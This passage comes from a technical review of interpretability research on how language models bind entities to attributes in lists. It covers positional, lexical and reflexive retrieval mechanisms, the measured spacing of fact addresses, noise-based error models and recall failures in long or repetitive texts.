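The second coordinate can separate attributes that would otherwise lie close together. Australia and China have the same relation index, so they would be in nearly the same place if they varied only along the relation direction, but they also differ along the entity direction. A grid also leaves more space between points. Twelve evenly spaced points on a line of length one are 0.09 apart, while the nearest points on a three-by-four grid with sides of length one are 0.33 apart.

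The drawback is that each attribute has more neighbors, which lead to different kinds of mistakes. Moving from China in the entity direction can lead to Australia, which belongs to the table, so the result is a binding error. Moving in the relation direction can lead to France, which belongs to the brush but is the answer to a different question.

Two coordinates are not always enough to separate the attributes. In some sets of stories, certain cells were missing from the map, and the score curves of several attributes overlapped heavily. Dai and colleagues attribute this partly to reducing the subspace to two dimensions. Attributes that look close on the map may therefore be farther apart along a third or fourth direction.

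It is also unclear exactly how the two coordinates combine. On a perfect grid, an attribute's address would be the sum of an entity part and a relation part. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) found that such a sum explained 99.8 percent of the variation in addresses in a two-layer model trained from scratch on an artificial retrieval task.

Larger models fit the pattern less well. Zhou used lists of four facts about two people and two relations, and estimated how activations change when a question switches to the other person, the other relation, or both. The first two changes were nearly perpendicular, as on a grid. But adding them led Qwen to the intended fact only 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for the change estimated by switching both at once. Zhou attributes this to the model addressing the four facts by their order in the list, where distances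 need not add up as they would on a grid.

Zhou measured the last token after the question, while Dai and colleagues found their grid at the attributes themselves. A model could store attributes on a grid and still look them up partly by order of mention. But Dai and colleagues could also steer both indices at the last token, which suggests that storage and lookup are not so cleanly divided.

### Errors without edits

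Neither paper by Dai, Heinzerling and Inui reports how error rates change with the distance between identifiers. In the 2026 experiments, accuracy fell as the researchers disturbed activations more strongly within the grid's subspace, while similar changes in random directions had little or no effect. They did not break down the wrong answers by cell, so it isn't known whether neighboring attributes replaced the correct ones.

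One comparison does involve errors by an unedited model. Feng and colleagues gave Tulu-2-13b texts about a nurse and a CEO who live in different countries, followed by the gender of the person in each country. The model almost always named the CEO's gender correctly when the genders matched the stereotype, but only about 56 percent of the time when the CEO was female and the nurse male.

Dai and colleagues applied their method to the same kind of text, using the activation at a gender word to predict which entity the word belonged to. They were right in 94 percent of the texts that contradicted the stereotype and 95 percent of those that matched it. The correct pairing was therefore usually recoverable even in the texts where the model made many errors. The regression learned from labeled texts with the same wording, and may pick up information that the model doesn't use. Even so, the stereotype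 probably caused most of these binding errors, rather than identifiers too close to tell apart.

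## Lists of up to twenty entities and the errors that land on neighbours

In the seven-box experiment, small shifts along the order direction made the model answer with a neighboring box's contents. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger extended the list to twenty entities in *Mixing Mechanisms*, presented at ICLR 2026. In the middle of a long list, where order is unreliable, models also use two other mechanisms, which find the answer through words.

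The experiments cover nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The ten tasks include finding the box that holds an object and the instrument that a person played. All nine models did two of the tasks, and Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten.

### Texts that separate three mechanisms

In an ordinary text, the order of the entities and the words lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of texts in which the two lead to different answers.

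| Place in the list | Original text | Paired text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers run the model on the paired text and copy the last token's activation at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. They then put this activation into the run on the original text. The model now has the information it was going to use to find Ann's food in the paired text, but has to apply it to the original list.

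Under the positional mechanism, the activation encodes which place in the list to look at, so the model should answer "jam", because Ann is second in the paired text and jam is second in the original. Under the lexical mechanism, the activation contains the word "Ann", so the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original. Under the reflexive mechanism, the activation contains a pointer to the word "pie", so the model should answer "pie" wherever that word now is. If the edit has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

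A question like "Who loves tea?" shows why the reflexive mechanism is needed. Because "tea" comes after "Tim", the activation at "Tim" cannot contain it, and the model can't search for a name marked with "tea". Instead, the model can follow a pointer back to "Tim", which the activation at "tea" can contain.

The model could also have answered "pie" because the copied activation already contained the retrieved word. To check this, the researchers replaced "pie" in the paired text with "cod", which appears nowhere in the original. The model did not answer "cod", so the activation must have contained a pointer to a word that the original text lacked. When they copied the activation one layer later, the model did answer "cod", because by then it had retrieved the word.

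### Position in a list of twenty

In lists of twenty groups (a group is one clause, such as "Ann loves ale"), position almost completely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last group. When it indicated a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers. All nine models showed this pattern, although position had more influence in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

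Which mechanism takes over in the middle of the list depends on what the question asks for. One task uses sentences such as "John performed rock music on the piano". If the question asks for the person, who comes first in the sentence, the model mostly uses the reflexive mechanism. It mostly uses the lexical mechanism for the instrument, which comes last, and a mixture of both for the type of music.

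Some answers matched none of the three mechanisms. These errors became rarer with distance from the place that the positional mechanism indicated. If the copied activation indicated the tenth group, for example, the model was more likely to name something from the ninth or eleventh than from the third. We would expect this if neighboring places overlap on the order direction, and Zhou's measurements of the spacing between fact addresses suggest a geometric reason for the overlap.

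The 20 percent for the middle of the list is a share of the edits in which the researchers made the three mechanisms disagree, so it does not mean the model gets 80 percent of the middle entities wrong.

### More entities or more text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B with every list length from 3 to 20. Position worked well for the first and last groups at every length, but it worked less well for the groups in between as the list grew. This explains why earlier studies with two or three entities found that position was enough.

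They also trained linear probes to predict which place in the list an activation belonged to, using lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. The probes easily identified the first and last groups, but the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups. This suggests crowding but doesn't measure distance, because two places can overlap either when their average activations are close together or when the activations for each place vary more from text to text.

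A list of twenty groups is also a longer text than a list of five, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with sentences that mention no entities until every text was as long as the one with twenty groups. The padding changed the results only slightly. The number of entities therefore matters much more than the length of the text, at least up to that length. The test does not separate the number of entities from a group's distance from the ends of the list, since the middle groups in a longer list are farther from both ends.

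### A formula for the combined signal

To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues give every group i a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex(i_L) · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref(i_R) · 1{i = i_R}

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. N is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centered on i_P, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of nearby groups. 1{i = i_L} equals one for group i_L and zero for all others, so the lexical mechanism raises only the score of i_L. The reflexive mechanism likewise raises only the score of i_R. The weights w determine how much each mechanism contributes to the score.

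The width of the bell curve depends on where i_P lies in a list of n groups:

σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The researchers estimated α, β, γ and the weights from data. The fitted curve is narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again toward the end.

The data came from Gemma-2-2B on the music task. With twenty groups, there are 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. The researchers made 150 interventions for each combination and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the twenty possible answers. They fitted the formula to 70 percent of these averages and held back the rest for validation and testing. The table shows the average similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities across the three kinds of question, from zero (no overlap) to one (identical).

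| Version of the formula | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with a single peak for position | 0.85 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive mechanisms only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position only, as a single peak | 0.44 |

A single peak for position does worse than equal probabilities because it rules out nineteen of the twenty answers. Replacing the peak with a bell curve raises the similarity from 0.44 to 0.76 without adding another mechanism. Much of the error in the older, purely positional account therefore came from the assumption that position is precise.

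The good fit doesn't show what happens in a single run, because an average over 150 runs can look like a broad bell curve whether the signal is broad every time or sharp but centered on a different group each time. Both would produce answers from neighboring groups. A broad signal would suggest that the model can't separate neighboring identifiers, whereas a sharp signal in the wrong place would suggest that it miscalculated the position.

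The formula only adds the three terms, so it also can't capture some interactions between the mechanisms. When the lexical and positional mechanisms indicated nearby groups, the lexical peak grew and the positional signal weakened. When the lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicated nearby groups, the lexical peak shrank.

### How a lexical peak rescues a blurred position

Suppose a text has twenty groups and the question is about the tenth. This example uses made-up values, with w_pos at 20, σ at 2 and w_lex at 3, and omits the reflexive mechanism. The positional term gives the tenth group a score of 3.99 and the ninth and eleventh 3.52 each. Converting all twenty scores to probabilities gives the first row of the table. The other rows shift the bell curve by one place, add the lexical peak, or do both.

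| Illustrative case | Tenth group (correct) | Eleventh group |
|---|---|---|
| Position centered on the tenth group | 32% | 20% |
| Position centered on the eleventh group | 20% | 32% |
| Position centered on the tenth, lexical peak on the tenth | 91% | 3% |
| Position centered on the eleventh, lexical peak on the tenth | 84% | 7% |

With position alone, an error of one place is enough to make a neighbor the most likely answer, but adding the lexical peak keeps the correct answer much more likely despite the error. At the start of a list, position alone may be enough. If σ were 0.5 instead of 2, the positional term by itself would give the correct group a probability of more than 99.9 percent.

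Real models behave much like this. In ordinary texts the mechanisms all indicate the same group, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with either the lexical or the reflexive one, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the answer both indicated. In a separate experiment on blocking attention between certain tokens, the model was 98 percent accurate before any blocking. The paper does not break this figure down by place in the list, but such high overall accuracy makes frequent errors in the middle unlikely.

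The researchers also made the lexical or reflexive mechanism refer to a word that was not in the original text, which made it useless. The model then relied on position, and its answers scattered around the indicated position. A blurred identifier therefore does not always cause a wrong answer, but it is likely to when nothing else distinguishes the entities.

### Models that rely less on order

The balance between the mechanisms depends partly on how a model encodes token positions. The models in *Mixing Mechanisms* all use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) in every layer. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Many newer models vary this encoding between layers or leave it out of some. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of intervention on 22 models, again with twenty entities. The table shows the percentage of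 answers that each mechanism explained in five of these models.

| Model | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other answer | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.6 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 36.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 33.0 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 14.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

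The positional mechanism explained more answers than either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism in all 13 models that use the same encoding throughout. In the nine models that vary the encoding, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the lexical or reflexive mechanism explained the most. The share of answers that fit none of the three mechanisms, which in *Mixing Mechanisms* clustered around the indicated place, falls with model size in the Qwen and Gemma 2 and 3 families. In Qwen3, it falls from 43 percent at 1.7 billion parameters to 30 percent at 14 billion. This suggests that larger models encode order more sharply or have better alternatives to it, although Enouen and Galhotra do not report where in the list these answers were.

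These models differ in many ways besides position encoding. For a cleaner comparison, Enouen and Galhotra used small models, with 665 million parameters, that other researchers had trained in the same way but with different encodings. One had rotary embeddings in every layer. Another had them only in the layers whose attention reaches back 128 tokens, and not in those that can attend to the whole text.

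The second model recorded order less accurately. A linear probe found an entity's place among twenty with 83 percent accuracy, compared with 95 percent in the model with full rotary embeddings. In both models, the probe could identify which object went with which box about 99 percent of the time. In the intervention test, 10.0 percent of the second model's answers followed position, compared with 17.6 percent of the first model's, and 68.6 percent followed the lexical mechanism, compared with 56.6 percent. Because the second model relied more on words, the share of answers that none of the mechanisms explained was also lower, at 20.0 percent compared with 24.1 percent.

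Relying on words may cause errors when the words are similar. Enouen and Galhotra hid four keys in a long text and asked for the number that went with one of them. Each key was made of four hyphenated words and was followed by its number. They did not edit any activations. The table shows accuracy for the model versions trained on texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Words that all four keys share | Rotary embeddings in every layer | Rotary embeddings in short-range layers only |
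|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 88.2% |
| 1 | 90.8% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 52.6% |

In versions trained further on texts of 32,000 tokens, 82 to 94 percent of the errors by the model with fewer rotary embeddings were binding errors, where it gave another key's number. The shared words are enough to explain these errors, as with the agents that chose the wrong Alex.

The shift toward the lexical mechanism is probably not the whole explanation. A third model, which combined short-range attention with rotary embeddings in every layer, followed position about as often as the standard model but also did worse on this task. Its errors were different, though, in that about half contained none of the four numbers.

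### Do unaided errors land on neighbors?

The number of entities affects how often unedited models make mistakes. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the number of pairs at which a model's recall falls halfway from its one-pair level to chance. In 11 models of up to 3 billion parameters, this threshold grew roughly as the 0.82 power of model size, so doubling the size raised it by about 77 percent. In a broader set of 29 models of up to 12 billion parameters, it ranged from 3 pairs to at least 24, the most they could test. The median was 3 for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for those trained with newer methods. Longer lists also made the texts longer, so these experiments do not separate the effect of the number of pairs from that of text length.

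It is less clear that the wrong answers come from neighbors. Ravulapalli and Chadha examined individual mistakes in seven models and found that the models gave a neighboring entity's word no more often than chance would predict. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that close identifiers cause most errors in ordinary recall. But their texts had 256 tokens of unrelated filler between the list and the question, and recall was best for the first pairs and did not recover at the end of the list. Position may work differently under those conditions than in *Mixing Mechanisms*, where the last group was among the easiest to find.

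Unedited models do confuse neighbors in a different task. In the N-back test, a psychological test of working memory, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the target, the letter N places earlier. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave this test to 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. When N was two, the median model wrongly reported a match for 79 percent of the letters that matched the one next to the target, and for 4 percent of other non-matching letters.

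Gong used a linear probe on model activations to test whether these errors occur because the identifiers lie too close together for the model to tell two places back from three. For the median model, the probe correctly recognized 95 percent of the false matches as coming from the wrong place. The activations contained the information about position, but it had little influence on the answer.

Gong then compared two ways of improving the models' performance. Focusing the most important attention heads more sharply on the tokens they already attended to most barely helped. Removing half of the information about which letters were at the other positions helped in 42 of 43 tests. Its median gain was 0.60 on a sensitivity scale where zero is chance, compared with at most 0.05 for sharper attention. So the main problem was interference, the unwanted contribution of the other letters to the decision.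 The task requires a comparison rather than an attribute, so the result may not carry over to lists of entities, but it shows that errors can favor neighbors even when the model has clearly distinguished their positions.

Ravulapalli and colleagues found something similar for binding errors. They used a probe to read the likely answer from a model's activations. When this differed from the model's answer, they pushed the activation toward the probe's answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by an average of 17 percentage points, without giving the model or the probe the correct answer. In some failed trials, then, the activations still contain enough information about the correct pairing to fix the answer.

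### Long texts and weak recall from the middle

Language models often recall information from the beginning and end of a long text better than from the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked for a connection to this effect by testing Gemma-2-2B on the box task with filler, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. They used up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, for a total of about 10,000 tokens.

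The mix of mechanisms changed little when filler expanded the text to ten times its original length. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and answers at or near the indicated place became slightly more common. The positional signal also became more diffuse. At 10,000 tokens, it had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, but was stronger in the second half.

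The researchers cautiously suggest that a weaker lexical mechanism combined with a noisier positional one might explain poor recall from the middle of long texts. They are right to be cautious, because the experiment measures how one small model responds to edits, not how well it recalls facts. The weak region also covers nearly the whole first half of the list rather than the middle.

The effect may have a cause unrelated to identifiers. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated how much each token influences a transformer's output before training. Tokens at the start have a lot of influence because every later token can draw on them, and the last token has a direct path to the output. Tokens in between have much less influence. Untrained versions of Qwen2 and GPT-2 showed this pattern with or without rotary embeddings. An untrained model has not learned any identifiers,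 so crowding cannot cause this part of the effect.

Training has not removed the weakness. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests how well models use a person's history, found that models were less accurate on information from the middle of histories of around 400,000 tokens or more. Giving the models a compact memory of the history did not eliminate the problem, which suggests that the length of the raw text is not the only cause.

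### Similar entries that accumulate

The lexical mechanism helps little when many entries share the same key. If a medical record contains fifty blood pressure readings, the words "blood pressure" do not identify the latest one, so the model has to rely on order. Psychologists call the disruption of newer memories by older ones proactive interference.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this in a wide range of open and proprietary models. Their texts give each of 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", a new value 3 to 400 times, with the keys in mixed order. The model then has to state the latest value of every key. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

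With few updates, the models' wrong answers were mostly the values just before the latest one. With more updates, the errors spread to much earlier values, and with very many, the models also gave values that had never appeared. The errors made with few updates resemble those in *Mixing Mechanisms*, which clustered around the indicated position, but the errors here occurred without any edits to the activations.

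Wang and Sun also kept the text the same and varied how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two keys but less than 5 percent accurate when asked about all 46. The length of the text can't explain this drop, although asking about more keys also requires a longer answer.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026) later tested 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 percent with 3 entries per key to 3 percent with 300. Accuracy on the first value held up better, at 96 percent with 50 entries and 25 percent with 300. The models differed widely on a summary score for the latest value, which has a maximum of about 188. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170 and OpenAI's o1 scored 22.

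When a model got the latest value wrong, it gave an earlier value of the same key 56 percent of the time and no value in most of the other cases. It gave a different key's value only 0.7 percent of the time, so almost none of these mistakes were binding errors as defined here. We would expect this pattern if the models can use words to tell keys apart but have only order to tell updates apart.

Neither study measures distances between identifiers, so neither can show whether updates become harder to separate because their identifiers lie closer together. Outside researchers could not measure these distances in proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

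## Measured spacing between fact addresses and how reliably each is reached

In October 2026, Zhou measured how far apart the identifiers were in lists of up to eight facts and tested how reliably an edit could redirect a model to each fact. The studies of long lists did not measure these distances. Edits redirected the model less reliably to facts whose identifiers had a close neighbor. This is the most direct evidence that spacing matters, but it comes from edited activations. Without edits, the same models answered nearly every question about four facts correctly.

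### Query states and ordinal vectors

A typical text states four facts, beginning with "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and asks what one of the people eats. Zhou calls the activation at the last token of the prompt the query state. In some middle and later layers, it should equal c + a_p + ε, where c is specific to the text, a_p is the fact address and ε is a remainder. Changing the question from Petra to Freya does not change c, so the difference between the two query states is a_2 − a_1 plus some noise. Averaging over many texts removes most of the noise and gives the ordinal vector from the first fact to the second. The names and foods rotate through all the places in the list, so the average does not favor any of them.

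In texts with two facts, the ordinal vector behaved as the formula predicts. The change in the query state for new names pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine between 0.88 and 0.93 in the three main models (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one). Reversing the order of the facts should reverse the vector, and when the order was reversed, the cosines were between −0.82 and −0.93.

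The next step was to add the vector to the query state of a new text, once and in a single layer. If the question is about Petra, adding the vector from the first fact to the second should make the model answer "amaranth". These edits worked 84.1 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-7B but only 36.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemma-3-4B in between. Random vectors of the same length worked at most 0.01 percent of the time. Vectors computed from the question without the facts never worked, and those computed from a list of the names alone worked at most 3.9 percent of the time.

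Zhou also replaced the whole query state with one from another text. If the question in the other text was about its third fact, the model tended to answer with the third fact of its own text. This worked 80.9 percent of the time in Qwen, 72.0 percent in Gemma and 51.3 percent in Llama, compared with 55.5, 44.3 and 25.8 percent for the ordinal vector on the same prompts. The average difference between two addresses therefore captures only part of the query state's information about place.

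### The order of facts and the order of names

When each fact has one subject, the third fact also contains the third name. To separate the order of facts from the order of names, Zhou used lists that begin "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For questions about names like Carol, the query state was closer to the address for the fact's position than to the address for the name's position in 99.2 percent of cases in Qwen and 96.2 percent in Gemma and Llama.

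Edits using ordinal vectors chosen by the order of facts gave the intended answer 65.3 percent of the time in Qwen, 34.0 percent in Gemma and 12.1 percent in Llama. Edits using vectors chosen by the order of names never gave the answer that name order predicts, and mostly left the original answer unchanged. This suggests that crowding depends more on the number of facts than on the number of names. If so, a text that mentions ten people in five facts would need five addresses.

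The verb makes little difference. A vector estimated from sentences about eating worked almost as well in lists about pets, cities, jobs, instruments and sports. When Zhou embedded the facts in short paragraphs, with varied verbs and unrelated sentences in between, the vectors from the lists still worked 44.5 percent of the time in Qwen, compared with 80.5 percent in lists with the same people and foods.

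When the question about a text changes, the order of the fact explains 66 percent of the resulting variation in Qwen's query state, 49 percent in Llama's and only 29 percent in Gemma's, with the rest in ε.

### Distances in lists of four, six and eight

To study crowding, Zhou repeated the edits in lists of four, six and eight facts. The shorter lists drew their names and foods from the eight-fact list. The table shows how often an edit produced the intended answer, averaged over all pairs of places.

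| Facts in the list | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.6% | 48.4% | 20.1% |
| 6 | 50.4% | 30.2% | 11.0% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 21.1% | 7.2% |

The rates for four facts are lower than before because these lists use different names and foods.

The addresses are arranged in order of mention, and the distance between neighboring addresses shrinks along the list. In lists of eight, the distance between the last two addresses was 0.44 times the distance between the first two in Qwen, 0.25 times in Llama and 0.13 times in Gemma. The success rate of edits followed a similar pattern. It was highest for the first fact, fell toward the middle, and rose slightly at the last fact in eight of the nine combinations of model and list length.

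Three lists with four, six and eight facts give 18 addresses per model, or 54 across three models. Zhou measured the distance from each address to its nearest neighbor and compared it with how often edits reached that fact. With each model's average subtracted, distance explained 82 percent of the variation in success. The rank correlation was 0.89, so the result is not due only to the first fact, which is far from the others and very easy to reach.

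The 54 addresses are not independent tests. The second fact, for example, has nearly the same address in all three lists. Distance also varies with a fact's place in the list and the length of the edit. The first fact has the most isolated address, and an edit needs a longer vector to reach it. An edit between two late facts uses a short vector, which may be too weak to displace the original answer. The correlation fits the idea that crowding makes facts harder to reach, but a causal test would have to move one address while keeping the fact's place in the list and the length of the edit the same.

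### Whether new facts squeeze the old ones

Adding facts could reduce the distances between addresses in two ways. The existing addresses might move closer together, or they might stay where they are while new ones appear at the end of the chain where addresses are already close together.

Zhou tested whether the addresses depend on the number of facts by cutting lists of eight after the second fact, the third, and so on. The activations at early facts can't depend on later ones, because information flows only forward. But the query state comes after the whole list, so the addresses could have depended on its length.

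Shortening the list hardly changed the relative positions of the fact addresses. Excluding the last fact of each shortened list, the vector from the first address to any other had a median cosine of 0.99 with the same vector in the full list, and its length changed by at most 8 percent. In Gemma, the second gap in the chain was always 0.62 to 0.66 times the first, the third 0.41 to 0.43 times, and the fourth 0.18 to 0.20 times. The first gap also kept its absolute size, which rules out an even shrinking of the whole chain.

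A fact's position counted from the start of the list predicted the gaps between addresses in lists of a new length, with an R² of at least 0.91 in each model. Its position counted from the end predicted them worse than the average gap did. So, at least in lists of up to eight facts, new facts add addresses close to the previous ones without moving the old addresses closer together.

Even so, adding facts to a list makes some of the existing ones harder to reach. In Qwen, edits reached the first fact 82 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the length of the list. By subtraction, they must have reached the other three facts in a list of four about 71 percent of the time on average, and the other seven in a list of eight about 26 percent. Even if edits never reached facts five to eight, the average for facts two to four would have dropped from at least 69 percent in the list of four to at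 most 63 percent in the list of eight.

This may be partly because the fourth fact is no longer the last. Its address hasn't moved, but it has a new neighbor closer than the old one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that probes confused middle positions more often as lists grew to twenty entities. New addresses near the old ones could cause this confusion even if the old ones stay put, but nobody has measured whether addresses keep getting closer together between eight and twenty entities.

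### How noise turns distance into errors

Zhou relates distance to the success of edits using the noise model from the start of this report. Zhou assumes that the remainder ε is random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, that the language model picks the nearest address, and that the edit is exact.

Suppose the edit aims at address a_p, and a_q is some other address. The component of the noise toward a_q is a normal random variable with standard deviation σ, so it carries the state more than halfway there with probability

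Φ̄(‖a_q − a_p‖ / 2σ)

where Φ̄(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. For instance, Φ̄(1) is about 0.159 and Φ̄(2) about 0.023.

Let d be the distance from a_p to its nearest neighbor. That neighbor alone causes an error with probability Φ̄(d/2σ), so the total error rate can't be lower. None of the other n − 1 addresses is closer than d, so each causes an error with at most this probability, and the total can't exceed their sum. The success rate therefore satisfies

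1 − (n − 1) Φ̄(d/2σ) ≤ success ≤ 1 − Φ̄(d/2σ)

With eight facts and a nearest neighbor 4σ away, the success rate is between 84 and 98 percent. At 2σ, the upper limit is 84 percent and the lower limit is negative, and so useless. The lower limit is pessimistic because it assumes that every other address is as close as the nearest one and adds up their errors as if they never overlapped.

When the addresses lie on a straight line, as in the earlier example with seven addresses, one can calculate the exact error rate.

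| Distance between neighbors | Error rate in the middle | Error rate at the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 2σ | 31.7% | 15.9% |

Addresses at the ends of the line are reached more reliably even when the spacing is even, because they have only one neighbor. Engineers face the same issue when they design sets of signals for a noisy channel. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare treat the minimum distance between signals as a basic measure of noise resistance, and the average number of nearest neighbors as a secondary one. On an evenly spaced line, four addresses have 1.5 nearest neighbors on average and eight have 1.75. With neighbors 4σ apart, going from four to eight addresses raises the average error rate from 3.4 to 4.0 percent, even though the spacing is the same.

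Psychologists call a similar pattern the bow effect. When people identify stimuli that vary along one scale, they do better at the ends than in the middle. *Absolute Memory for Tempo in Musicians and Non-Musicians* found that people were worst at identifying the middle tempo, 101 beats per minute, but best at producing it. A disadvantage in the middle can therefore depend on the task used to test for it.

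Uneven spacing adds to the first address's advantage. The next table uses the proportions measured in Gemma and assumes that the addresses lie on a straight line with a first gap of 4σ. The line and the amount of noise are made up for illustration.

| Address | Error rate with four facts | Error rate with five facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 30.1% | 30.1% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 55.2% |
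| 5 | | 35.2% |

Adding a fifth fact nearly triples the error rate for the fourth and leaves the first three unchanged. The same effect explains why success can rise again at the last fact, as Zhou found. If the gaps keep shrinking, the last two addresses are each other's nearest neighbors, so nearest distance alone can't explain the rise. The second-to-last address does worse because it has another neighbor on its other side.

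Adding facts probably does more damage in real lists than in this example. The subtraction for Qwen shows a drop among facts two to four, and the true drop is likely much larger than the minimum unless edits almost never reached facts five to eight.

### Successful edits and correct answers

Zhou repeated the test with four facts in Qwen models of different sizes, and the results show how much the success rate of edits can differ from a model's accuracy.

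| Model | Correct answers without edits | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.6% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.9% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 34.6% |

The 14-billion-parameter model makes fewer mistakes than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, but edits work much less often in it. The prompt format also affects how often edits work. In Qwen2.5-3B, edits succeeded 72.2 percent of the time with a plain prompt and 48.0 percent with the model's chat format, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

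The success rate also depended on the layer, falling in Gemma from 44.3 percent in one layer to zero in the next. When Zhou instead used the text's own query state for the other question, the edit still worked 96 percent of the time. The information was still there, but the difference between two addresses was no longer the same in every text.

A similar separation appears during training. Zhou tested ten training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 17 billion tokens, the model did no better than chance, yet the order of facts already explained 29 percent of the variation in its query states. Between 210 billion and 3.9 trillion tokens, accuracy rose from 67.4 to 89.2 percent, but the success rate of edits in layer 16 fell from 50.1 to 14.6 percent, as the layers where edits work best shifted.

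Gemma's edits failed 46 percent of the time in lists of four, while its unedited answers were wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. Under the noise formula, for an address in the middle of an evenly spaced line, these error rates correspond to distances of about 1.5σ and 6.6σ. The addresses are the same in both cases, so the noise would have to be more than four times as large for the edits as for the unedited answers.

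A likely explanation is that ε is only partly noise. In an ordinary run, it may contain the name in the question and other details that help the model find the right fact. After an edit, the address belongs to Freya's fact, but ε still comes from a question about Petra, and the prompt still names her. This conflict does not occur in ordinary runs. Averaged addresses may also lie closer together than the states that the model distinguishes.

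Llama's results do not fit the noise model. If a model always picks the nearest address, its average success rate can't be lower than chance, however close the addresses are. Guessing among eight facts would succeed 12.5 percent of the time, but edits in Llama reached the intended fact only 7.2 percent of the time. The rates for four and six facts were also below chance. Many edits must therefore fail for reasons other than noise between neighbors, perhaps because they are too weak to change the answer.

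The formula also predicts that failed edits mostly lead to the nearest address. Zhou scores each edit by whether the model gives the intended answer, which does not test this prediction.

The formula also assumes that noise is equally large in every direction. In texts with two facts, however, most of the change between questions lay in a plane, so the query state does not vary equally in every direction. One direction of the plane encoded order, and the other encoded which people the text named, including whether a woman or a man came first. When noise is unequal, σ in the formula should be the standard deviation along the line between the two addresses. For example, a neighbor 2 units away, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in its direction, would cause errors 2.3 percent of the time, while a neighbor 3 units away, with a standard deviation of 1.5, would cause them 15.9 percent of the time.

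One experiment does contain mistakes by an unedited model. Zhou gave Qwen texts in which two people each eat one thing and carry another, with the facts in a mixed order:

- Alice eats the apple.
- Bob carries the peach.
- Alice carries the pear.
- Bob eats the plum.

When asked what a person eats, Qwen sometimes named what that person carries. This happened in 6.4 percent of all the questions about eating and carrying. These are not binding errors as defined here, because the item named does belong to that person. In both orders that Zhou used, another fact came between the two facts about one person, so the shared name is a more plausible cause than a close address.

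### Why the first fact does so well

Isolation is only one possible reason for the first fact's advantage. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained models to recall lists of words in any order. A recurrent network that processed the list from left to right recalled the first words almost perfectly and usually began with the first one. T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, was about equally likely to begin with any word in the list. The two networks differ in other ways, but the result suggests that processing text in one direction can favor the beginning.

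Models without attention also favor the beginning. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) studied Mamba models, which update a running summary of the text. When every fact used the verb "likes", the models recalled the first and last facts well and the middle ones less well. The researchers traced the advantage of the first facts to particular channels in the summary, and disrupting these channels greatly reduced that advantage. Using a different verb in each fact improved recall of the middle facts, but the models still recalled the first and last facts better. Zhou's longer lists use the same verb throughout, which may make their middle facts harder to recall than they would be in more varied text.

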